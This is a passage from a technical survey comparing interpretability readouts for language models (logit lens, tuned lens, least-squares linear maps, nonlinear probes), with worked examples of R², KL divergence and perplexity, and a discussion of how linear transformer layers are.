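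Outlier coordinates can also determine which vectors count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the cosines over the remaining 765 accounted for only 23% of the variation in the original cosines. They also set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not dominate the model's behavior, although the mismatch was milder in BERT. To correct for this, they standardize each coordinate before comparing vectors, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardizing the targets this way also makes the two versions of R² identical.

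A two-coordinate example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose the large coordinate is ±9.95 and the small coordinate is ±1, independently and with equal probability, so their variances are 99 and 1. Suppose also that the output is a choice between two words and depends only on the small coordinate, with one word's logit exceeding the other's by four times that coordinate's value. The model then gives the more likely word a probability of 98%. A map that reproduces the large coordinate exactly but always predicts the small one's average, zero, gives each word 50%. The table compares this map with one that reproduces the small coordinate exactly and always predicts zero for the large one (ignoring normalization).

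| Score | Map misses the small coordinate | Map misses the large coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-weighted R² | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Coordinate-averaged R² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| Top-1 agreement | 50% (chance) | 100% |
| KL divergence | 0.60 nats | 0 |

The variance-weighted R² and the cosine both favor the useless map, and the coordinate average gives the two maps the same score. The coordinate average also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has a variance of 50 and the useless map's error has a variance of 0.5 in each, so its coordinate-averaged R² rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Averaging over coordinates therefore reveals a dominant direction only when that direction lies close to one of the axes.

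Real models can come close to the 99-to-1 ratio. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models and found 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and a map reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{1-R^2_{\text{var}}}{1-w}$$

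Delisle and Tan found that this formula held to within 0.2% for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a few learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The formula is arithmetic, so it applies equally to a linear shortcut.

The problem varies by model, layer and token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% when Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. This may explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) needed hundreds of directions to capture most of the variance in the closely related Llama-3-8B, but only one or two in models with very large activations. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was 93% to 94% at two earlier layers and 11% at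 the last. A high variance-weighted R² may therefore be much more informative for one target layer than for another in the same model.

### Variance and importance

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps only its high-variance directions. Salfati used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, and found the directions of greatest variance on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text. Salfati then projected the hidden states at blocks 3 to 8 onto those directions and measured perplexity on 16 held-out samples. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better.

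| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

A reconstruction with a variance-weighted R² of about 0.95 can thus make the model useless. But this comparison doesn't show that high-variance directions are unimportant, because it includes no other set of eight directions, and any eight might have done as badly.

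Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, ran the missing controls on the last layer of the same model. Two directions held 90% of the variance there, and removing all variation along them, while keeping their average values, cost nothing on a held-out passage. This is much better evidence that the dominant directions matter little. On the other hand, no small linear subspace worked well:

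| Final-layer directions kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 768 | 29 |
| 32 with the most effect on word scores | 236 |
| 32 with the highest variance | 269 |
| 32 random | about 29,000 |

Most of the damage in Salfati's experiment therefore probably came from keeping too few directions rather than from choosing them by variance. High-variance directions were far better than random ones, so variance is a poor guide to the top two directions but not to all of them. In the last layer of Pythia-70m, where variance is spread widely, choosing 32 directions by variance worked slightly better than choosing them by effect on word scores, with a perplexity of 276 compared with 285.

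Keeping the averages was essential in Quemy's test. Other researchers have found that setting the largest coordinates to zero destroys a model's performance. Quemy attributes this to the model's reliance on their nearly constant value rather than the small variation around it. This is another reason to fit the shortcut with an intercept.

### Scores to report together

R² cannot support a claim about readouts because it is calculated without the unembedding. Unless R² is perfect, the linear map and the model can predict different words, and they can predict the same words even when R² is low. Yom Din and colleagues saw a mild mismatch between R² and word agreement in a 24-layer GPT-2, where they ran some layers normally and replaced the others with linear maps. Choosing the layers to replace by the highest R² worked well when they ran up to half of the layers. When they ran more than half,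 other choices matched the full model's top word more often.

Weighting the squared error by the output's sensitivity helps only partly. Quemy used the averaged second-order approximation to KL divergence to predict how many directions GPT-2's last layer needs for a perplexity within 15% of normal. The prediction was about 128, but the measured number was 384 to 512. Quemy attributes the gap to rare tokens, which hardly affect the average and produce errors too large for the approximation.

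For the hidden state, a researcher should report the variance-weighted R², the median R² over coordinates, and the share of variance along the largest direction at the target layer, each with and without the first token. For the predicted words, the researcher should report at least top-1 agreement and the KL divergence, with the model's distribution as the first argument. Precision at k and surprisal add information about near misses, provided the researcher states which distribution supplies the tokens and which one scores them, and also gives the model's own surprisal.

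Splitting the word scores by token frequency is also useful. Quemy compressed GPT-2's last hidden state with small trained networks and recorded how many dimensions each token needed to keep the rise in its loss below 0.5 nats. Eight dimensions were enough for 34% of tokens, but 39% needed more than 128, and those were mostly rare tokens. A readout could therefore reach a respectable average by doing well on commas and common words while failing on the names and content words that researchers usually want a lens to show.

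## How the linear map compares with the logit lens and the tuned lens

A least-squares map and the tuned lens both match a model's output far more often than the logit lens does. Most published comparisons use only the logit lens as a baseline, so they can't show how much of this agreement comes from the hidden state, the fitted matrix or the training objective. Adding more baselines separates these contributions.

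### Seven baselines

The table runs from the least flexible readout to the most flexible.

| Readout | What it uses | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | Nothing from the text | Agreement due to word frequency |
| Current-token prediction | The token at this position | Agreement due to common word pairs |
| Logit lens | The hidden state, with no fitting | How far the state already lies in output coordinates |
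| Logit lens plus a constant | The same, and one fitted vector | The average effect of the later layers |
| Least-squares map | A fitted matrix and constant | Linear predictability |
| Tuned lens | The same form, trained on the output | The effect of the training objective |
| Nonlinear probe | Any function of the same hidden state | What a linear map misses |

Scores don't have to rise in this order. The logit lens has no fitted parameters, so it can do worse than a prediction that ignores the text.

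Under KL divergence, the best constant prediction is the model's average output distribution $\bar p$. Its score is

$$K_{\text{constant}} = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(p)]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A readout that scores no better than this agrees with the model no more closely than word frequencies do.

The current-token prediction is the model's average output for each current token. A researcher can build it as a lookup table from a large corpus, or approximate it with a least-squares map from layer 0, where the hidden state holds only the token and its position. If a readout at a later layer does better, it is probably using information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. The baseline also helps detect a known failure of the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the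 logit lens's top prediction was often the input token.

Belrose and colleagues' debiased logit lens adds a constant vector $b_\ell$ to the hidden state before decoding it, giving $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + b_\ell))$. A least-squares map can also rotate and rescale directions in the hidden state, which adding a constant cannot do, so the difference between the two indicates how much the map's matrix contributes.

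A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network that predicts the model's output from the hidden state, shows how much a linear map misses. Write $y$ for the final hidden state and $m(h)$ for the average of $y$ over all texts that produce the same $h$ at the layer being read. The squared error of an affine map then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y-(Ah+b)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert m(h)-(Ah+b)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert y-m(h)\rVert^2$$

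Yan and colleagues point out that the least-squares solution is the affine function closest to $m(h)$, so it makes the first part as small as an affine map can. A good enough nonlinear probe could remove that part. The second part comes from information at other positions, so no readout of a single hidden state can remove it.

### Least squares against the logit lens

Yom Din and colleagues compared their regression maps with the identity, which amounts to the logit lens when the target is the last layer. In both the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 24-layer BERT, regression had the higher coordinate-averaged R² across the network. The difference was larger in BERT, where the identity failed completely between most pairs of layers. BERT's well-predicted pairs fell into two groups, roughly the first and second halves of the network, which suggests that its hidden states change less linearly around the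 middle.

The results for words followed the same pattern. In GPT-2, the regression map's agreement was 28% to 45% in early layers, and it stayed more than 20 percentage points above the identity's until layer 44. Four sizes of GPT-2, with 12 to 48 layers, had nearly the same curves when plotted against relative depth. In BERT, the regression map led by more than 17 points at most layers. Over the first ten layers, the identity's precision was close to zero even at k = 10, while the regression map's ranged from 8% to 52% depending on the layer and k.

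The current-token baseline suggests caution in interpreting GPT-2's early agreement. The low end of its range, 28%, probably comes from the first layers, where the hidden state contains little besides the current token. If so, much of the early agreement reflects which words tend to follow which, and context accounts for the rise to 45%.

BERT provides a cleaner test because every hidden state in that experiment comes from the same mask token. At layer 0 the states differ only by position, so a map from layer 0 can do little more than predict the same word every time. From layer 3 onward, the map matched BERT's top word more than 25% of the time. Most of that agreement probably depends on context, because a single word is unlikely to be BERT's top choice at about a quarter of random positions in Wikipedia.

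The regression map also differs from the identity in two ways. It can rotate the hidden state and, if some combination of coordinates hardly varies, it can imitate a constant. Without results for the logit lens plus a constant, we can't tell how much of the map's 20-point lead comes from the constant. It is unlikely to explain most of the lead in GPT-2, since the logit lens already works fairly well on that model.

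Yom Din and colleagues also checked by hand whether the readouts made sense. They took 50 news sentences with a masked word and judged the top five words from each method at each of BERT's 25 levels (the embeddings and 24 layers). A word counted as plausible if it fitted the sentence grammatically. The regression map's words were plausible 85.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the identity. The identity had more plausible words than the regression map in fewer than 4.3% of the 1,250 cases.

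One of their examples shows why plausibility is weak evidence about the computation. The sentence was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by the mask. At layer 12, the regression map's top five words were all years, such as 2009 and 2008, while the identity gave words like "cyclist" and "emergencies". BERT's final top five were all months. These years look sensible, but they don't show whether BERT first predicted a year and then switched to a month. The layer-12 state may encode only that a date is likely, and regression would turn that into whatever final state is typical for dates.

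### The tuned lens against the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on 16.4 million tokens per model, using perplexity on the actual text as their main measure. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer and model size, both on the Pythia models, a family of open models trained on the same data, and on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Its results also varied less between models.

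Perplexity compares a readout with the real next word rather than with the model's output, but the two are closely related. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of words, then

$$\log\frac{\text{perplexity of the readout}}{\text{perplexity of the model}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)]$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution and $q$ the readout's. A KL divergence of 1 bit per token therefore doubles the perplexity. Real models are only roughly calibrated, so this is an approximation, but it explains why a lens trained on KL divergence also does well on perplexity.

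The logit lens performs poorly partly because it is biased. Its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was 4 to 5 bits, even though Belrose and colleagues let the last transformer layer run normally for both lenses. For scale, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens.

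These figures measure the distance between two averages, and KL divergence has the property that

$$\text{KL}\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\,\|\,\mathbb{E}[q]\big) \le \mathbb{E}\,[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)]$$

The logit lens's average divergence at a typical position must therefore be at least 4 to 5 bits in those layers. A readout can avoid much of this error just by giving each word about the right probability overall, without extracting anything more from the hidden state, so the logit lens is easy to beat on such a model.

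Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the tuned lens's advantage comes almost entirely from its constant, which is the same for every input. Over the first third of the network, the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens associate with each vocabulary word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the two lenses almost never had the same top word. A tuned lens with a matrix close to the identity and a large constant would produce this pattern.

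This is strong evidence about the lens they trained, but it has two possible explanations. Sonnet 4.5's early hidden states may contain little that a linear map can use to predict the output, or training may have stopped before the matrix became useful. Belrose and colleagues start each matrix at the identity and train for 250 steps with a penalty on large weights. A lens trained in a similar way could learn the constant quickly and leave the matrix almost unchanged, for the same reason that gradient descent converges slowly on a regression problem.

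In GPT-2, at least, some matrices give useful predictions from early layers. They agree with the model's first choice 28% to 45% of the time. A lens that always predicts the same word could hardly do that, because it matches only when the model's first choice is that word. Fitting a least-squares map to Sonnet 4.5's early layers would show whether useful matrices exist there too. A fully trained tuned lens cannot have a higher KL divergence than a least-squares map on the training data, so if the least-squares map did clearly better, the tuned lens would be undertrained. If the least-squares map did no better than a constant prediction, the early layers would hold little linearly readable information about the next word.

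The tuned lens's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) studies models that convert images into vectors, which the language model processes like tokens, and reports the share of these visual tokens for which a lens gives an interpretable word. The tuned lens was 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens in one pairing of language model and image encoder and worse in the other three. In the pairing where the logit lens worked reasonably well, the tuned lens helped in early layers but fell 31 to 44 points behind in layers 24 to 31. One likely reason is that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-word distribution, which has little to do with the image at an image position. Interpretability and output agreement are also different measures, so a lens can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

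### Least squares against the tuned lens

Yom Din and colleagues introduced the linear shortcut in the same month of 2023 that Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, and each paper mentioned the other. Belrose and colleagues planned a comparison as future work, and Yom Din and colleagues wrote that comparing the accuracy of the two methods would be valuable. The closest later result does not make that comparison.

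*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) compared the logit lens with a method it calls the tuned lens on four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. In the terms used here, though, that method is an affine least-squares map, because it was fitted by linear regression, with an intercept, to predict the final hidden state. Over the first ten layers, it matched the models' output slightly better than the logit lens, but all the methods did poorly there.

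Other work also blurs the distinction between the tuned lens and a linear map fitted by least squares. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) defines the tuned lens by its KL objective, then notes that the released Patchscopes code, which it used, contains a least-squares solver instead. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* also describes the tuned lens as linear regression between hidden states. Comparing tuned lens results across papers therefore requires checking how the lens was fitted in each.

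The small lead in *Patchscopes* may also understate what least squares can do. According to *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, the code fits each map on 8,000 text samples. A hidden state in LLaMA 2 13B, one of the four models, has 5,120 numbers, which leaves only about 1.6 samples per coefficient. The formula for Gaussian inputs gives an expected inflation of

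$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} = \frac{5120}{8000-5120-1} \approx 1.78$$

The unexplained error on new text would then be almost three times that of a map fitted on unlimited data. If Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the same number of samples for their published figures, their regression baseline was very weak, and a lens could easily beat it.

A fair comparison would give the linear map and the tuned lens the same data and the same treatment of the last transformer layer. Training a second tuned lens from the least-squares solution instead of the identity would also help. If the second lens reached a clearly lower KL divergence than the first, the difference would come from incomplete training rather than from the objective.

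### What nonlinear readouts add

*Patchscopes* also provides evidence about what affine maps miss. The experiment inserted a hidden state from one prompt into a second, unrelated prompt of repeated words ("cat → cat; dog → dog" and so on), let the model finish its computation on the second prompt, and read off the next word. This readout is nonlinear because the model's own later layers produce it, but those layers cannot access the original text. From layer 10 upward, the readout matched the original output better than both the logit lens and the regression map in all four models, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22.

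The result suggests that a single hidden state often contains enough information to determine the next word, but in a form that an affine map cannot fully use. The size of the difference is less certain because the regression map may have been fitted on few samples. The better score also doesn't mean that this readout describes the state at layer 10 better, since the later layers may be carrying out the missing steps and producing an answer that the model hadn't yet reached at that depth.

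*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports the same conclusion with tuned lenses. Linear methods detected answers at later layers than nonlinear methods did. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens let linear methods detect answers at earlier layers but did not close the gap. On geography questions at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the linear score rose from 0.26 to 0.70. The researchers trained their lenses on 100 million tokens, and their Pythia lens gave results very close to those of the lens released by EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, so poor training is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

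A nonlinear probe's score is best seen as an estimate of the highest agreement with the output that any readout of this one vector could reach. If a tuned lens already comes close to that score, nearly all the information the vector carries about the output is linearly readable, and a more complicated lens could agree with the output only slightly better.

### Calculating what a lens adds

Suppose a researcher scores all seven readouts at one layer on 3,000 held-out positions, each from a different document. The numbers below are invented.

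| Readout | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 4% | 4.1 |
| Current-token prediction | 22% | 2.9 |
| Logit lens | 12% | 5.0 |
| Logit lens plus a constant | 24% | 2.8 |
| Least-squares map | 41% | 1.9 |
| Tuned lens | 47% | 1.5 |
| Nonlinear probe | 52% | 1.3 |

The tuned lens beats the logit lens by 35 points. Adding a constant gains 12 of those points, replacing the identity with a least-squares matrix gains another 17, and training on the output adds only the last 6. In the table, the logit lens is worse than a constant prediction on KL divergence but better on top-1 agreement, which can happen when it often assigns high probability to the wrong word.

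The simplest measure of what the lens adds is the difference from the least-squares map, 47 − 41 = 6 points. To compare layers where the baseline is very different, it helps to divide by the room for improvement:

$$\text{added agreement} = \frac{a_{\text{lens}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - a_{\text{baseline}}} = \frac{0.47-0.41}{1-0.41} \approx 0.10$$

For KL divergence, where zero is perfect, the corresponding figure is

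$$\frac{K_{\text{baseline}} - K_{\text{lens}}}{K_{\text{baseline}}} = \frac{1.9-1.5}{1.9} \approx 0.21$$

The tuned lens eliminates about a tenth of the baseline's misses and a fifth of its KL divergence. It does better on KL divergence because it is trained to minimize it. Reporting only the KL result would make the improvement look twice as large as it does when measured by misses.

Both readouts face the same positions, so the uncertainty depends on where they differ. Say the lens alone matches the model at 300 positions and the baseline alone at 120. The difference is 180 out of 3,000, or 6 points, and its standard error is

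$$\frac{\sqrt{300+120-180^2/3000}}{3000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Treating the two scores as independent would nearly double this, to 1.3%. The 300 positions where only the lens succeeds are also the best to read by hand, because where both succeed, the lens and the baseline have the same top word.

A tuned lens's results also vary with the random seed used in training. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained the same tuned lens on the smallest GPT-2 from three seeds, and the KL divergence at the last layer ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. The least-squares map has an exact solution, so it doesn't vary in this way. But if retraining a lens could reverse its lead over the map, that lead is little evidence that the lens is better.

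If a lens doesn't agree with the output more often than the least-squares map does, its agreement is no evidence of anything beyond linear predictability. In the example, a new lens with 41% agreement might still be excellent, because correct intermediate steps such as "Mars" count as misses. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens has a higher KL divergence from the output than even the logit lens through most of the network, yet Gurnee and colleagues found that it recovers known intermediate steps more often than either of the other lenses.

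A lens's disagreement with the model's output can be informative. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives language models sequences from a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. In early to middle layers, the tuned lens's predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. The paper proposes that the model forms a nearly optimal prediction and that later layers then move away from it, perhaps because of patterns learned from ordinary text. A lens that closely matched the output would not have revealed this. But an affine map fitted over many sequences averages out some of the model's errors, so its readout could be more accurate than the output even if the model never formed the better prediction.

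### The tuned lens is also an affine map

The tuned lens and the least-squares map have the same form, so comparing them arguably tests the training objective and not the kind of map. If both were equally unfaithful to the computation, the comparison would not show it.

Like the least-squares map, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens are linear before the unembedding, so comparing them can't show whether a linear readout is adequate. Testing that requires a nonlinear probe. The least-squares map can show how much agreement a map can reach without using the vocabulary in its fitting. When it scores 41% and the tuned lens scores 47%, most of the tuned lens's agreement doesn't depend on having learned to match words.

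The objective matters more than one would expect from the similar scores. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained tuned lenses on the smallest GPT-2 in two versions, one with an unrestricted matrix and one that adds a matrix of rank 384 to the identity. Their KL divergences from the model, averaged over the 12 layers, were 0.543 and 0.539, but the two lenses chose the same top word at only 79% of positions. They explain that very different matrices can produce similar output distributions because the matrices need to agree only on hidden states that actually occur, and only in ways that the unembedding preserves. Some of the differing choices are probably near-ties between words. Even so, KL divergence from the output clearly doesn't determine a lens's top word, which is usually what researchers quote when they describe what a model is computing.

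*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that regression estimates what the model will represent at the final layer from what it represents now, and so picks up correlated concepts that later layers have yet to compute. This is the main reason for doubt, and changing the objective doesn't remove it. Training on KL divergence rewards such predictions even more directly, so a tuned lens that beats the least-squares map may just be better at predicting the answer.

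## How to measure how linear the remaining layers are

A close match between a least-squares map and the model's output does not by itself show that the layers the map bypasses are nearly linear. Several papers describe transformer layers as approximately linear, but the phrase covers at least four different claims, and one can be true of a model without the others being true.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
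|---|---|---|
| Small update | A layer's output is close to its input | Compare the size of the update with the size of the hidden state |
| Linear update | What a layer adds is a linear function of its input | Regress the update on the input |
| Linear span | One matrix predicts the hidden state several layers later, on average over text | Regress the later state on the earlier one |
| Pointwise linearity | Some matrix gives the exact output for each input, but every input needs its own matrix | Freeze the model's internal weightings at one input |

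A linear shortcut tests only the linear-span claim.

### How the carried-over input raises R²

A layer's output is $h' = h + u$, where $u$ is the update. A matrix that predicts $h'$ from $h$ can reproduce the carried-over $h$ exactly, so all of its error comes from $u$. Regressing $h'$ on $h$ therefore leaves the same squared error as regressing $u$ on $h$, and only the variance in the denominator differs:

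$$1 - R^2_{\text{output}} = \big(1 - R^2_{\text{update}}\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(h')}$$

Here Var is the variance summed over all coordinates. If the update has 4% as much variance as the output, $R^2_{\text{output}}$ is 0.96 even when a linear map explains none of the update. The formula also holds for a span of layers, with $u$ as the sum of their updates. That sum is usually larger relative to the hidden state, so $R^2_{\text{output}}$ is less inflated.

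The best-known claim of near-linearity has this problem. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported a linearity of 0.99 between adjacent layers in models such as GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. Their score takes the centered hidden states of two layers, scales each set to a total squared length of 1, and subtracts the smallest possible squared error from 1:

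$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert_F^2$$

This score equals the variance-weighted R² of an affine fit, evaluated on the same vectors used to fit it. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the score dropped markedly when they subtracted each layer's input from its output, and they attribute the high original scores partly to the layers' small updates. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) similarly points out that even a highly nonlinear feed-forward network gives an approximately linear layer if it adds little to the hidden state.

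Updates can become less linear even as they get smaller. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with an extra penalty that pulled the hidden states of neighboring layers toward the same direction. The updates became less linear, and the larger model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that more nonlinear processing compensated for the reduced variation between layers.

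*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, argues that transformer layers aren't linear just because every hidden state is a sum of updates. The sum is linear in the updates, but each update depends nonlinearly on the ones before it. A network that overwrites its state at every layer also fits the additive form, with a weight of 1 on the last layer's output and 0 on all the others. The additive form therefore can't justify the logit lens, which has to be judged by its results.

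### Untrained networks as a control

Razzhigaev and colleagues computed their linearity score at successive checkpoints of several open models and found that it fell, on average, during pretraining. This is evidence against treating a high score as a sign of what a model has learned, because a score that reflected learning should be lower in untrained networks.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) helps explain why. Fernando and Guitchounts computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, for OLMo 3 7B before and after training. They measured how closely the directions a layer responds to most strongly match the directions it writes to. This measure is 1 for a symmetric matrix, such as the identity, and about 0.016 for a pure rotation.

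| Layers of OLMo 3 7B | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Beyond the first layer, the untrained network's eigenvalues also clustered near 1, so each of these layers was close to the identity. Such a network would almost certainly have a very high linearity score, even though it can't predict text.

The inflation is probably worst in late layers. In the trained Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts divided the norm of the update's Jacobian by the norm of the whole layer's. This ratio fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so the carried-over input makes up more of what late layers do.

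*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports that linearity increases with training, where linearity means how straight a path a hidden state follows through the layers. To measure this, the researchers scaled each layer's step to length 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A straight line scores 1, and steps in unrelated directions would score about $\sqrt{L}$, or 5.7 for 32 layers. The average was 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones. This doesn't conflict with the falling linearity score, because a nonlinear layer can still push the hidden state in the same direction as the layer before it.

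### Single feed-forward blocks

Whipp's regressions avoid the inflation because they leave out the carried-over hidden state. They cover all 12 feed-forward blocks in each of three small models: the smallest GPT-2, Pythia-160m, and llama-160m, which has the architecture of Meta's LLaMA models. The values are R² on held-out text.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
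| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Linearity doesn't rise or fall steadily with depth, and which blocks are linear varies between models. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of blocks and activation function (GELU, a smooth threshold), but their middle blocks differ by about 0.5 in linearity. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than architectural. The spread within GPT-2 supports this, because its blocks share one design but range from 0.22 to 0.996. The comparison between models is weaker evidence because Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel and encodes position differently.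 Balogh considers these differences the likely reason GPT-2 models are easier to linearize.

R² is also a poor guide to what happens when a linear map takes a block's place in the running model. Whipp made these replacements one at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, from a baseline of about 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m:

| Block replaced | R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
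| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

In llama-160m, two of the most linear blocks each raise perplexity far more when replaced with a linear map than block 10 does, though block 10 is much less linear. Whipp then added a small set of products of input features to the linear map for block 0. This raised R² by only 0.002 but reduced the perplexity increase from 76 to 43, so a tiny share of the variance accounted for almost half of the increase.

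Replacing a block with a low R² can also raise perplexity only slightly. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, R² was only 0.04 to 0.07, but replacing one of them raised perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1, from a baseline of 19.8. Sampling error may explain part of the low R². If Whipp used the same 15,000 to 30,000 tokens as for the smaller models, the formula for Gaussian inputs suggests that a map fitted on unlimited data would reach an R² of 0.12 to 0.23. That is still far from linear, so the small rise in perplexity probably means that the model can do without most of what one of these blocks adds.

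Balogh ran similar replacements in larger models. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, replacing any one feed-forward network raised perplexity by 0.4% to 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% to 513% and was largest at the first layer. Balogh fitted each map on 10,000 tokens, or about four per input coordinate in Pythia-2.8B, so some of the increase there reflects poor fits. But sample size doesn't explain the gap between the two families, because Pythia-160M had more samples per coordinate than GPT-2 Large and its perplexity still rose by 8.6% to 118% at the five layers Balogh tested.

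### Several blocks in a row

R² values for single layers don't determine the R² of a span. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $(x, 0)$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. One layer writes $0.1|x|$ into the second coordinate, and the next multiplies that coordinate by 100:

$$(x,\,0) \;\to\; (x,\,0.1|x|) \;\to\; (x,\,10|x|)$$

Linear maps predict the outputs of the two layers with an R² of 0.996 and 1, respectively. But no linear map can predict $|x|$ from $x$ better than the average of $|x|$ does, and $10|x|$ has about 36 times the variance of $x$, so the R² of the span is only 0.03. If the second layer erased its second coordinate instead, the span would be exactly the identity, even though the first layer's update isn't linear at all.

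Salfati saw single-layer linearity break down in Mistral 7B, a model with 32 blocks. A linear map fitted to each whole block's update had an R² that rose with depth:

| Block | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the update | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

When Salfati replaced the last block with a linear map, perplexity rose by only 1.71. But replacing five blocks one after another lowered R² from 0.94 to 0.60 and raised perplexity by 151. Each replacement adds an error that the residual connection carries forward, and it also gives later blocks hidden states unlike those they normally process. Salfati concludes that a block is approximately linear only for the inputs that the intact earlier blocks produce.

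The size of this collapse is convincing, but the individual R² values are less so. The maps had only two training tokens per input coordinate, and the formula divides by the update's total squared length rather than its variance, so a constant update counts as linear structure. Salfati also gives an R² of about 0.95 for GPT-2 at every depth listed, including blocks 15, 25 and 31, although this version of GPT-2 has only 12 blocks.

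A linear shortcut avoids this collapse because it doesn't chain approximations. A researcher has to measure its R² over the whole span, because multiplying the individual layers' R² values won't give the correct value.

Retraining changes what a replacement experiment measures. Balogh replaced feed-forward networks in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium one at a time, starting in the middle, and fine-tuned the remaining layers for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity was the same as at the start after five replacements and 72% higher after 12. Replacing all 12 at once, without fine-tuning, raised it by 246%.

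Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowers perplexity on Wikipedia anyway, and the rest of the model can learn to partly compensate for the replaced networks, so this result doesn't show that the five networks had been computing linear functions. Balogh controlled for the effect of fine-tuning in a longer run with four networks replaced. The linearized model's perplexity ended 13.5% below the original model's, while an unmodified model with the same amount of fine-tuning ended 14.8% below it. After 2,000 steps of that run, the linearized model's perplexity on passages of fiction was 39% above the original's. Evidence about the layers of an existing model should therefore come from replacing them without retraining.

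### Attention, feed-forward networks and normalization

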